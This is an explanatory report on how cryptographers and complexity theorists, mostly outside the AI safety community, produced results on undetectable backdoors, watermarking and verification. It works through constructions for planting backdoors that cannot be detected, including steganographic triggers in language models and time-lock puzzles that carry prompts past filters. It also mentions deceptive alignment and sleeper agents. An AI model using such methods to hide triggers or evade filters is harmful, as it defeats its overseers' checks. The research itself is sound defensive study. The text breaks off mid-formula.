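# Why alignment-relevant cryptography and complexity results arose outside the AI safety community

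## Which results are meant, and what does it mean that they came from outside?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including when nobody can check every answer. Research on it grew up around a fairly small set of organisations, funders and online forums whose stated aim is to prevent harm from advanced AI. This report calls them the safety community. Some of the sharpest mathematical results that bear on alignment arose outside it. Several came from cryptographers, who study how to keep secrets and check identities when an enemy is present, and complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs. This report calls both groups theorists, meaning researchers in theoretical computer science. Most of them were working on problems in their own field.

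### Three families of results

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its behaviour on inputs carrying a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, given standard cryptographic assumptions. Alignment researchers worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to behave differently later. A backdoored model also behaves well in tests and differently when triggered, but a person added that behaviour on purpose.

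A watermark is a statistical signal in a model's output that only the holder of a key can detect. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist best known for quantum computing, designed one for language models while on leave at OpenAI. Its relevance to alignment is less obvious. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson reports that colleagues sometimes tell him they care about stopping a superintelligence, not about catching students who cheat. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as coming from it.

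The remaining family concerns verification, where a weak checker must verify the claims of a stronger and possibly dishonest party. One example is PAC verification, which means checking that a given model is close to the most accurate one available, with fewer resources than learning it again would take. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning.) This bears directly on alignment because people who supervise systems more capable than themselves are in the weak checker's position.

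### Two communities

Members of the safety community start from a danger and look for anything that might reduce it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, is the most mathematical example. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to watch a model during training, identify the structure it acquires, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model against the estimate. This would not require a catastrophe to appear in a sample of the model's behaviour. Most of the community's work is more experimental. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers,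 who had up to eight hours each.

Both pieces appeared on blogs rather than in conventional journals, Winer's on ARC's own and Chen and colleagues' on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic. Forums matter too. For example, evhub (2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for an internal Anthropic audience and posted it on the forum LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments. The community now also has a peer-reviewed outlet, the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Work in all these places seems to earn credit by plausibly contributing to safety, and a good experiment can earn as much as a theorem. Aaronson goes further and describes the field's recent progress as "almost entirely empirical".

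Theorists start from a question about computation. Or Zamir, who wrote the backdoor paper with three others, told the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for its article *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022) that his research focuses mainly on "proving what computers can't do" and why. The article introduces his co-author Shafi Goldwasser as a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and his co-author Vinod Vaikuntanathan as a winner of the Gödel Prize, which goes to papers in theory. Theorists publish mainly through refereed conferences and value new definitions, hard proofs and surprising impossibility results.

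A problem's importance to the world motivates theorists less than an outsider might expect. When readers of Aaronson's blog asked what would get him to work on alignment, he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer. In *OpenAI!*, the 2022 post announcing his leave, he admits to "an absolutely terrible track record" on topics he merely feels he should work on. A natural problem, as the term is used here, is one that a theorist would choose by the field's own standards, without anyone asking.

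### The ideas the theorems rest on

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. School multiplication is efficient because doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work, and multiplying two 300-digit numbers takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. Guessing a 300-digit combination is inefficient because each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. When theorists write that nobody can detect something, they nearly always mean that no efficient algorithm can detect it.

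Cryptography needs problems that have no efficient algorithm, and theorists have to assume that particular problems qualify. Such a belief, unproved but widely tested, is called a hardness assumption. For example, 2 to the sixth power is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. Recovering the exponent 6 from the remainder 9 is easy because there are only ten exponents to try. With a suitable 600-digit prime in place of 11, computing the remainder still takes only a few thousand multiplications, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method can recover the exponent, at least on an ordinary computer. A function that is easy to compute and hard to undo in this way is called a one-way function. The backdoor paper also uses problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The task is to find short vectors, which Goldwasser and colleagues assume is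 hard even for quantum computers.

The central notion for the backdoor theorems is computational indistinguishability. Suppose a tester A receives a sample from one of two sources, P or Q, and answers 1 or 0. The tester's advantage is

|Pr[A answers 1 on a sample from P] − Pr[A answers 1 on a sample from Q]|.

A tester who answers 1 on 51% of samples from P and on 50% of samples from Q has an advantage of 0.01. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter n (for example, the length of a key) grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed power c. An advantage of 1/2^n is negligible, but one of 1/n^5 is not. At n = 100, the first is about 10^−30 and the second is 10^−10. P and Q may still be quite different, and a tester with unlimited time might be able to tell them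 apart, because the definition only covers efficient testers.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A truly random function would assign each input a string of coin flips and return the same string whenever that input is repeated. Storing those strings would take 2^128 entries for 128-bit inputs. A pseudorandom function instead computes its outputs from a short key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function, even by choosing the inputs. Anyone with the key can recompute the outputs later, which makes watermarks possible. A language model can use the outputs to pick words in a way that looks like ordinary chance, and the key holder can check whether a text fits those choices.

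A digital signature uses two keys. Alice uses the private key to compute a tag for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody else can produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing her tags on many messages they chose. Valid pairs of message and tag are therefore easy to recognise but practically impossible to find without the private key, which makes them useful as a secret trigger.

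An interactive proof is a protocol in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover and catches false claims with high probability. In the textbook example, a colour-blind judge holds two balls that a friend claims are red and green. She puts them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the friend can always tell. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the judge that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

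### The cryptographer's routine

These tools belong to a method that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, set out in the first lecture of an MIT course on 3 February 2026. The cryptographer defines the task, models the adversary and defines what it would mean for a solution to be secure. The cryptographer then either constructs a solution and proves it secure under some assumption, or proves that no construction can be secure. The adversary may use any strategy within limits on computing time. Security against every such strategy is a much stricter standard than surviving the known attacks.

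The backdoor paper follows the routine closely. The task is outsourced training, in which a bank pays a company to build a model that approves or refuses loans, and the company is the adversary. A backdoor counts as undetectable if the tampered model is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone with an efficient detector could use it to break a cryptographic assumption, so no such detector exists if the assumption holds. The security guarantee protects the attacker, which reverses the usual roles.

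Cryptographers call such an argument a win-win, since either the solution is secure or somebody learns how to solve a famous hard problem. Impossibility proofs are useful to them too. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list three responses to one: weakening the definition of security, weakening the adversary, or looking for a new kind of assumption. Their example from alignment concerns filters that use little compute to screen the prompts going into a large model. A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes a set amount of computation to open, so a prompt inside one can pass a filter that lacks the compute to open it and reach a model that has enough. They combine such puzzles with steganography (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text) to show that efficient filtering of this kind must fail.

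This routine may not suit machine learning. The same lecture contrasts cryptography, which moves from theory to practice, with an AI field that is "empirically driven" and "optimistic", and warns students that they will need new ideas. The case for trying the routine is that experiments alone can continue without settling a question. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that earlier work on backdoors used "undetectable" loosely, which leads to a cycle in which groups announce ever better attacks and ever better detectors.

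### Four markers of "outside"

A result counts as coming from outside the safety community if the researchers' employers, their funding, the venue where they presented the work, and their stated reason for doing it lie mostly outside that community. This is partly a matter of judgement, but these four markers make the judgement easier to check. The markers do not always agree, and researchers may have had reasons they did not state publicly.

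| | Backdoors: Goldwasser and colleagues | Debate: Irving and colleagues | Watermark: Aaronson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | UC Berkeley, Simons Institute, MIT, Institute for Advanced Study | OpenAI | OpenAI, on leave from the University of Texas |
| Funder | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Venue | FOCS 2022, a leading theory conference | Online preprint | Talks and his blog |
| Stated motive | Customers who cannot trust the firm that trains their model | Aligning AI that people cannot judge unaided | Recognising AI-written text, within a job on alignment theory |
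| Verdict | Outside | Inside | Mixed |

The backdoor paper is easy to classify as outside work. Its funder is harder to identify than the researchers' employers, because an academic paper can draw on salaries, fellowships and several grants at once, but the other three markers all place it outside. The attacker in its example is a fictional company called Snoogle that sells loan applicants a way to get approved, and its reference list contains nothing on alignment.

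Debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two models argue and a weaker judge decides, is the clear case of a result from inside the AI safety community. Irving, Christiano and Amodei were all at OpenAI when they wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018). They open the paper with the need for AI systems to learn human goals, and they thank participants in a retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group concerned with risks from advanced technology. Yet the paper's theoretical core is complexity theory. "Inside" and "outside" therefore describe the circumstances in which work was done, and are little guide to where its mathematics comes from.

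Aaronson's watermark falls between the two. He developed it at an AI company that had hired him to think about the foundations of alignment, but he used a tool from cryptography, and the watermark's most immediate use was telling machine text from human text. He also kept 30% of his time for quantum computing in Texas and planned to return to it.

### A porous boundary

Some people have worked in both theoretical computer science and AI safety, and Paul Christiano is the best example. As an undergraduate at MIT he took a course with Aaronson, and his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money, banknotes that the laws of quantum physics would make impossible to forge. He then did a doctorate at Berkeley with Umesh Vazirani, who had also been Aaronson's adviser. Aaronson describes the doctorate as quantum computing, while the alignment podcast AXRP (2021) describes it as learning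 theory and dates it to 2017. Both fields are part of theoretical computer science, and Christiano worked part-time on AI safety during the doctorate. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation in which he advised Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety work, on the risks of AI.

Christiano went on to OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team and co-wrote the debate paper. In *AMA*, a 2021 question session on a forum, he says he left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and he founded ARC to do it. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, announced his appointment to the government's AI Safety Institute. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), by November 2026 he was head of ARC and had recently joined OpenAI's board.

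Aaronson followed him, his own student, into AI safety, and credits him with bringing most of complexity theory's intuitions to the field. When Aaronson arrived in 2022, the safety researchers he met were more enthusiastic than he was about the relevance of complexity theory, and wanted to discuss whether its theorems on interactive proofs could help people verify a powerful AI. So the results can't have come from outside because nobody in the safety community knew or cared about this kind of mathematics.

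## Why did cryptographers start proving theorems about backdoors in machine learning?

The cryptographers attribute their interest to outsourcing. Training a good model takes computing power and expertise, and an organisation that lacks either will probably pay a supplier to train one. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to know how much control a dishonest supplier could keep over a model after delivering it.

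In the paper's example, a bank uses a classifier built by Snoogle to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank can fairly easily check the classifier's accuracy by holding back some past cases and testing it on them. But spot checks reveal little about rare inputs. Snoogle could make the classifier approve any application carrying a tiny alteration, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank would also want to test for this kind of tampering, and the paper is about whether it can.

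Zamir explained in TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) that the group also had a broader motive, which was to study failures caused by malice rather than accident. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Vaikuntanathan compares the study of machine learning's weaknesses to the cryptography of the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no general theory of why. Goldwasser helped end that period in 1988, when she and two colleagues published the first digital signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security. Kim complains that cryptography and machine learning have grown apart, and Goldwasser hopes they will exchange ideas again, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s.

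The 2022 paper contains nothing on AI alignment in its text or reference list. It calls on researchers in machine learning and security to respond.

### An old worry with a new object

The paper's references support this account, which helps because people tend to tidy up their motives when they talk to journalists. Cryptographers had worried about backdoors in their own systems for decades. In 1997 Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how to use cryptography to plant a backdoor in a cryptographic system. Goldwasser and colleagues call that work prescient, and they use cryptography in much the same way to plant backdoors in machine learning models.

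"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) also cites Dual EC, a random number generator in an American government standard. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that predicts its output. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 greatly strengthened the suspicion that someone had kept such a secret. One of the 2022 paper's constructions also corrupts only the random numbers.

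The other main source of this work was research on delegated computation. Goldwasser had worked for years on interactive proofs for checking outsourced computation, and in 2021 she and others extended the idea to machine learning. A natural next question was what an untrusted trainer could do without being detected. The backdoor paper identifies a gap in such checks, because proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data is not enough if the trainer also chose the random numbers.

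Cryptographers also already had the tools. They have long based secrecy on problems that are hard to learn, which Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion, described to Quanta Magazine as the "dark side of learning". In 2020 Sanjam Garg and colleagues put signature checks into classifiers to protect them from attackers, and Goldwasser and colleagues later used a similar technique to attack classifiers. Backdoors were a natural problem for cryptographers because the adversary and the tools were familiar and nobody had yet written down the definitions.

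### Definitions written for a dishonest supplier

In the formal version a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier h̃ and also returns a secret key bk. The second, Activate, takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the outputs 1 and −1 stand for "approve" and "refuse". As before, no efficient tester may be able to tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier.

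Most of this comes from the bank's situation. The trainer is the adversary, so Backdoor can be any efficient algorithm. The backdoor has a key because Snoogle wants to sell access, not just break the model. The tester has to run in polynomial time because a real bank has limited computing power, and because a tester with unlimited time could search for inputs that trigger the backdoor.

How a client can test an outsourced model depends on why it outsourced the training. A company with no machine learning experts hands over its data, accepts whatever model comes back and tries it on new cases. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this kind of test can't reveal it. A company that has the experts but lacks the computers specifies the architecture and training method itself, then studies the finished weights. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if this inspection can't reveal it either.

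The definition of non-replicability also fits the bank story. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many altered inputs does not help anyone to alter a new one. Without this property, Snoogle's first customer could learn to alter inputs and compete with it. The formal definition compares an attacker who can request altered examples with one who cannot, and requires that the attacker with access do at most negligibly better. The definition is comparative because many classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the output even though nobody planted them. A definition that forbade outsiders from finding any such change might be impossible to satisfy. However, the comparison leaves open whether the key gives its holder any advantage, and this later caused problems.

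### A signature check inside any model

The first construction works on any model. Treat an input as a string of bits in three parts: a long part w, a single bit y and a block σ that is just long enough to hold a digital signature. Snoogle trains an honest model h and delivers this one instead:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To force an output, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) with its private key and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. With a 512-bit signature and a million-bit image, that is at most 513 bits, or about one in 2,000.

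The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds a difference has forged a signature. Nobody can do that efficiently if the signature scheme is secure, and secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. The security of the signatures also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

Reading the model's code may well reveal that there is a backdoor, but it does not help anyone trigger it. Kim told Quanta that the extra module might be a plain "if" statement in Python. A client who knows where the signature goes has an easy defence, which is to overwrite that part of every input with random bits. Choi and Wu (2026) suggest this in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture that Vaikuntanathan gave at MIT on 7 April 2026.

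Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoor can survive extra training. They take three copies of a network and let a majority vote decide the output, so changing any single weight in one copy cannot change the vote. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a slight change to it would affect the result. Here that effect is always zero, so training leaves the network exactly as it was. The construction is rather contrived, but it works for every network and every training objective.

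Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta that the result did not surprise him but that it gave some of his field's intuitions a firm basis for the first time. His assessment seems about right for the first construction. A programmer could have guessed that a large program can hide a secret password, but the cryptographers contributed the definition and the guarantee.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

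The second construction is more surprising, because the supplier follows the client's instructions almost to the letter. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. The trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly at random from between 0 and 1, then adjusts only the weights wᵢ during training.

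A malicious trainer draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. It looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud in nearly every direction, but in one secret direction the points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers. The backdoor key bk points across the layers, and the trainer spaces them so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding bk to the input.

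To see the effect on a single feature, write θ for 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) and k + ½ for ⟨g, bk⟩. Then

cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) = cos(θ + 2π(k + ½)) = cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ.

The key adds an odd number of half turns to the angle, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, if θ is 60 degrees, the feature equals 0.5. If ⟨g, bk⟩ is 3.5, the key adds three and a half turns, which brings the angle to 240 degrees, where the cosine is −0.5. Every feature changes sign in this way, so the whole sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

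In practice ⟨g, bk⟩ is only close to a half-integer, so each feature picks up a small error. These errors could matter if the sum were almost zero without them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained classifier is never too close to undecided on a valid input.

Telling pancakes from an ordinary Gaussian is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which cryptographers believe does not exist. The rest of the argument reduces this problem to detecting backdoored models. Someone with an efficient detector could take a batch of points that might be Gaussian or pancakes, run the ordinary training procedure on top of them, and give the resulting model to the detector. The detector's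 output would show which kind of points they were, which would contradict the lattice assumption.

The bank can therefore read every weight, the training data and even the random numbers Snoogle says it used, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. Its best remedy is to supply the random numbers itself or make Snoogle prove they are genuine.

But this backdoor is easy to copy. The altered input minus the original is exactly the backdoor key, bk, so a customer who compares the two versions of one loan application can use the backdoor on any other.

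The paper's appendix sketches a similar backdoor for a simple network built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The proof relies on a different assumption, that finding a planted cluster in a random network is hard. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the tester's advantage in this case tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It could shrink as slowly as 1/n, for example, which falls short of the original paper's standard.

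### The problem with the second construction

In a talk he posted in December 2025, Aaronson said that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had recently pointed out "technical issues" with the 2022 paper, but he did not say what they were. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe one such issue in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) and thank Christ and Gunn for it. Since Vafa is a coauthor, this issue is very probably at least part of what Aaronson meant.

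The 2022 paper proves that the key holder can flip any decision and that nobody can detect the backdoor. It does not address whether someone without the key could flip decisions just as well. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider can efficiently outperform the key holder in the Random Fourier Features construction.

The cosine features oscillate so quickly that shifting an input by a distance r in a random direction reduces the correlation between a feature's old and new values to e^(−2π²r²), which is about three in a billion at r = 1. After a shift of that size, the classifier's answer should be close to a coin toss, so a few tries should be enough to flip it. The secret key has a length of at least 2, which suggests that someone without the key can get the same result with a smaller change.

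An experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the construction in ordinary Python. In their main test, the real key flipped 87% of decisions and a random fake key flipped 49%. The gap is evidence, as they say, that the backdoor responds to the right key. But if a random change flips a loan decision half the time and attempts are independent, an applicant needs only about two attempts on average and has little reason to pay Snoogle.

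This refutes the 2022 paper's claim that its second construction gives the supplier a special power. The paper said that its backdoors need far smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples do, which is wrong for this construction. The proof of undetectability still holds, because it concerns whether anyone can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, not how useful the key is. The signature construction is also unaffected, since nobody without the private key can trigger its backdoor. The paper also warned that a backdoored model could look identical to a robust one, meaning a model with no adversarial examples. That warning seems to lose its white-box illustration, because an honest model of this type is not robust either, but it keeps the black-box one.

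Collins and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same proof. The proof requires the error in ⟨g, bk⟩ to be at most d^(−b), where d is the number of input coordinates, and sets b slightly above a + 10, where a describes how close the classifier can come to being undecided. But with m features, the argument needs m^(a + ½) to be smaller than d^b. If a is 1 and m is d^20, b must exceed 30, but the proof sets it only slightly above 11. The gap is easy to fix because the attacker can choose a larger b. When Collins and colleagues raised b from 1 to 3 in their code, the real key's success rate rose from 87% to more than 99%.

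Vaikuntanathan's April 2026 lecture presents the second construction differently. In the notes by Choi and Wu, ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number for a secret shift s, so adding s turns every angle through complete circles and leaves the output unchanged. Instead of flipped decisions, the attacker gets what the lecture calls semantic collisions, which are pairs of very different inputs for which the model gives the same output. The notes don't explain the change. They also define non-replicability more strictly than the 2022 paper did, requiring that nobody without the key can find a nearby input that flips the output.

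### Stronger backdoors

The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) showed that it could, provided that scrambling models before delivery is normal practice. In their version of the bank story, an AI consultancy replaces Snoogle and scrambles its finished model, supposedly to protect trade secrets and private training data. The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same thing. Under that practice, they prove, the consultancy can hide a backdoor in any neural network, even from a client who reads all the weights.

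Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the attack to language models. An attacker can hide a signature in the last digits of a salary, but text has no such digits, so they use steganography to hide the trigger in the wording. The result is limited because it requires indistinguishability obfuscation, and known methods are far too slow for practical use. Honest models must also be obfuscated, because otherwise a client could tell them apart from backdoored ones.

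Bogdanov and colleagues build their backdoor from collisions instead of obfuscation. Their networks begin with a layer that multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A, which turns n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers can do almost anything, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Inputs have to be whole numbers within a fixed range. The trainer plants a secret whole-number vector z for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the later layers receive nearly the same values for x and x + z, whatever x is.

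They also close the gap that Christ and Gunn found, by defining the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The ratio compares the closest collision an efficient outsider can find with the worst collision the key gives its holder. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage over outsiders. Under standard lattice assumptions, the strength of their construction grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

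Undetectability here is statistical, so it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. However, the tester's advantage can be as large as about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is not negligible. For a layer that compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this is about 0.1.

Bogdanov and colleagues still begin with outsourced training, and they add that a few laboratories now train the models that everyone else builds on. But they seem at least as interested in the fact that a standard component of machine learning contains a hard lattice problem that nobody put there, even though cryptographic systems usually need careful design and small changes tend to break them. They also suggest a benign use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove ownership of a model.

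### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

If clients cannot detect a backdoor, they can still try to remove it. Zamir compared this to hand sanitiser, which works whether or not your hands are dirty. The 2022 paper already contained one method, smoothing, in which the client adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and averages the answers. This disables a backdoor that depends on a small, precise change to the input. But the client has to choose the amount of noise in advance, and a supplier who knows the amount can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

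Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Vafa and Jonathan Shafer published a different defence in 2025. Vafa explained it in a lecture, and Alam and Saalmann (2026) wrote it up in *Backdoors in ML*. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a few sums and you do not know which ones. To compute x + y safely, you can pick a random number r, use the calculator to find x + r and y − r, and then use it to add the two results. You then repeat this with new values of r and take the most common answer. Whoever corrupted the calculator cannot make your particular sum fail, because you never enter it directly.

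The same trick works for polynomials. One can find the value at a point by drawing a random line through it, querying the model at other points on the line and computing the value from its answers. In the simplest setting, a polynomial of degree 2 needs three such points. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right with probability at least two thirds, and repetition makes the result more reliable. Goldwasser and her co-authors extended this from finite number systems to real numbers, where it is harder to choose points on the line that look like typical inputs.

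The defence comes with a proof and does not depend on the size of the attacker's change. But it requires the true relationship in the data to be close to linear or polynomial, and most of what people want from a language model is probably neither. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language has any such structure. Goldwasser also spoke to the AI industry about removing undetectable backdoors, in a 2024 talk at the OpenAI Forum.

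### From theorems to working models

The Random Fourier Features backdoor remained mainly theoretical for four years, until Collins and colleagues implemented it using only two standard Python libraries. One of the researchers lists an email address at the US National Security Agency, which is widely suspected of planting the Dual EC backdoor. The backdoored model was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%), and six statistical comparisons found no significant difference between the two.

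This confirms that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of undetectability, because the theorem covers every efficient test and six tests are a tiny sample. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, with at most 128 input coordinates, and that the hardness of the lattice problem is a claim about what happens as the numbers grow. Nobody knows whether it offers any protection at that size. They also did not test smoothing or further training.

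Eggen and colleagues attacked modern image classifiers, including a Vision Transformer, which is the same general type of model as today's language models. They slightly strengthened a direction that the trained network already used to separate two classes, whereas the 2022 work hid its signal in a random direction. The attack succeeded consistently, and none of five known defences removed it without ruining the model. But they only conjecture that it is undetectable. No one knows the distribution of weights that honest training produces in a deep network, so it is hard even to state what a proof would have to show.

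The bank's supplier controls the whole training process, which gives it an important advantage over the many attackers who can only slip bad examples into the training data, a method known as poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these attackers cannot get cryptographic protection for a secret trigger rule that reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. Training that installs the rule from labelled examples is also a method for learning the rule from them, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training again and recover the rule.

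Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this well. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker would try to keep scarce. Kaneko cites the Alignment Research Center's work on backdoors alongside the 2022 paper and borrows a test phrase from Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study, so by late 2026 at least one author was drawing on both communities.

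Kaneko's theorem does not apply to the 2022 constructions because Snoogle does more than label data. It writes the signature check into the model or chooses the random numbers. Data poisoning cannot produce this kind of undetectable backdoor, so a cryptographer who had begun with it, as most earlier research on backdoors did, would not have found one.

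## How did watermarking pass from an AI company to cryptography conferences?

Cryptographers chose the backdoor problem themselves, but they took up watermarking after Aaronson found the problem and a first solution in 2022 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. Within two years, cryptographers with no job in AI safety had developed a theory of watermarking.

### A problem that suited a theorist

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a November 2022 talk to a student club in Austin, Aaronson said he had wanted a project that OpenAI could deploy in a current system, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that nothing would meet all three conditions.

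The idea came partly from trolls on Aaronson's blog. In April 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that they had been impersonating other people very convincingly, and he realised that GPT would make this much easier. It would also help students to cheat and governments to flood forums with propaganda. Most of the misuses he could think of depended on hiding AI's role in the writing, so a reliable way to detect it would make those misuses harder.

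He considered two simpler remedies. OpenAI could log everything GPT writes and search the log, but the answers might leak what other customers had been doing. It could also train a classifier to recognise machine-written text. But the whole purpose of a language model is to write what a human would write, so any fixed classifier should get worse as the models get better. (Existing classifiers had already attributed portions of the Bible to a machine.)

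Watermarking also appealed to a theorist because a watermark works as a wrapper around the model, so nobody has to understand what happens inside the network. He told Filan, "Here we can actually prove something."

### How the scheme works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives every candidate token i a probability p_i, and ordinary software then draws one token at random with those probabilities. Aaronson changes only the draw. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key and a short string of tokens ending in candidate i, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. OpenAI's prototype used strings of five tokens. The software then emits the token with the largest value of

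r_i^(1/p_i).

An unlikely token has a small p_i and therefore a large exponent, so it wins only if its r_i is very close to 1.

To anyone without the key, the r_i look like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any t in that range,

Pr[r_i^(1/p_i) ≤ t] = Pr[r_i ≤ t^(p_i)] = t^(p_i).

Token i wins with the value t if its own value lands at t, which has density p_i · t^(p_i − 1), and every other token's value falls below t. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i, so the chance of that is t^(1 − p_i). Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives

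Pr[token i wins] = ∫₀¹ p_i · t^(p_i − 1) · t^(1 − p_i) dt = ∫₀¹ p_i dt = p_i.

With the watermark, each token still appears with exactly the probability the model assigned it. Aaronson says this surprised people at first because they expected a stronger watermark to make the text worse.

To check a text, the key holder recomputes r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). This requires neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. If the text was written without the key, each r is a random number between 0 and 1, and the average score per token is ∫₀¹ ln(1/(1 − r)) dr = 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so the average is higher.

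Suppose two candidate tokens have p = (0.7, 0.3), and the function returns r = (0.3, 0.9). The first token's value is 0.3^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.18 and the second's is 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70. The second token is chosen, although the model gave it a lower probability, and it scores ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. One such score doesn't show that the text is watermarked, because unmarked tokens often score that high by luck. But over many choices with these probabilities, watermarked text averages about 1.45 per token, so 100 tokens would score around 145, while 100 unmarked tokens would score around 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

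The method fails when the model has no real choice. If one token has probability 1, it wins whatever its r is, and its score carries no information. Aaronson's example is "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT is more than 99% sure of "hill". The relevant quantity is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choices are. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a checker needs grows like

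(1/δ²) · log(1/α),

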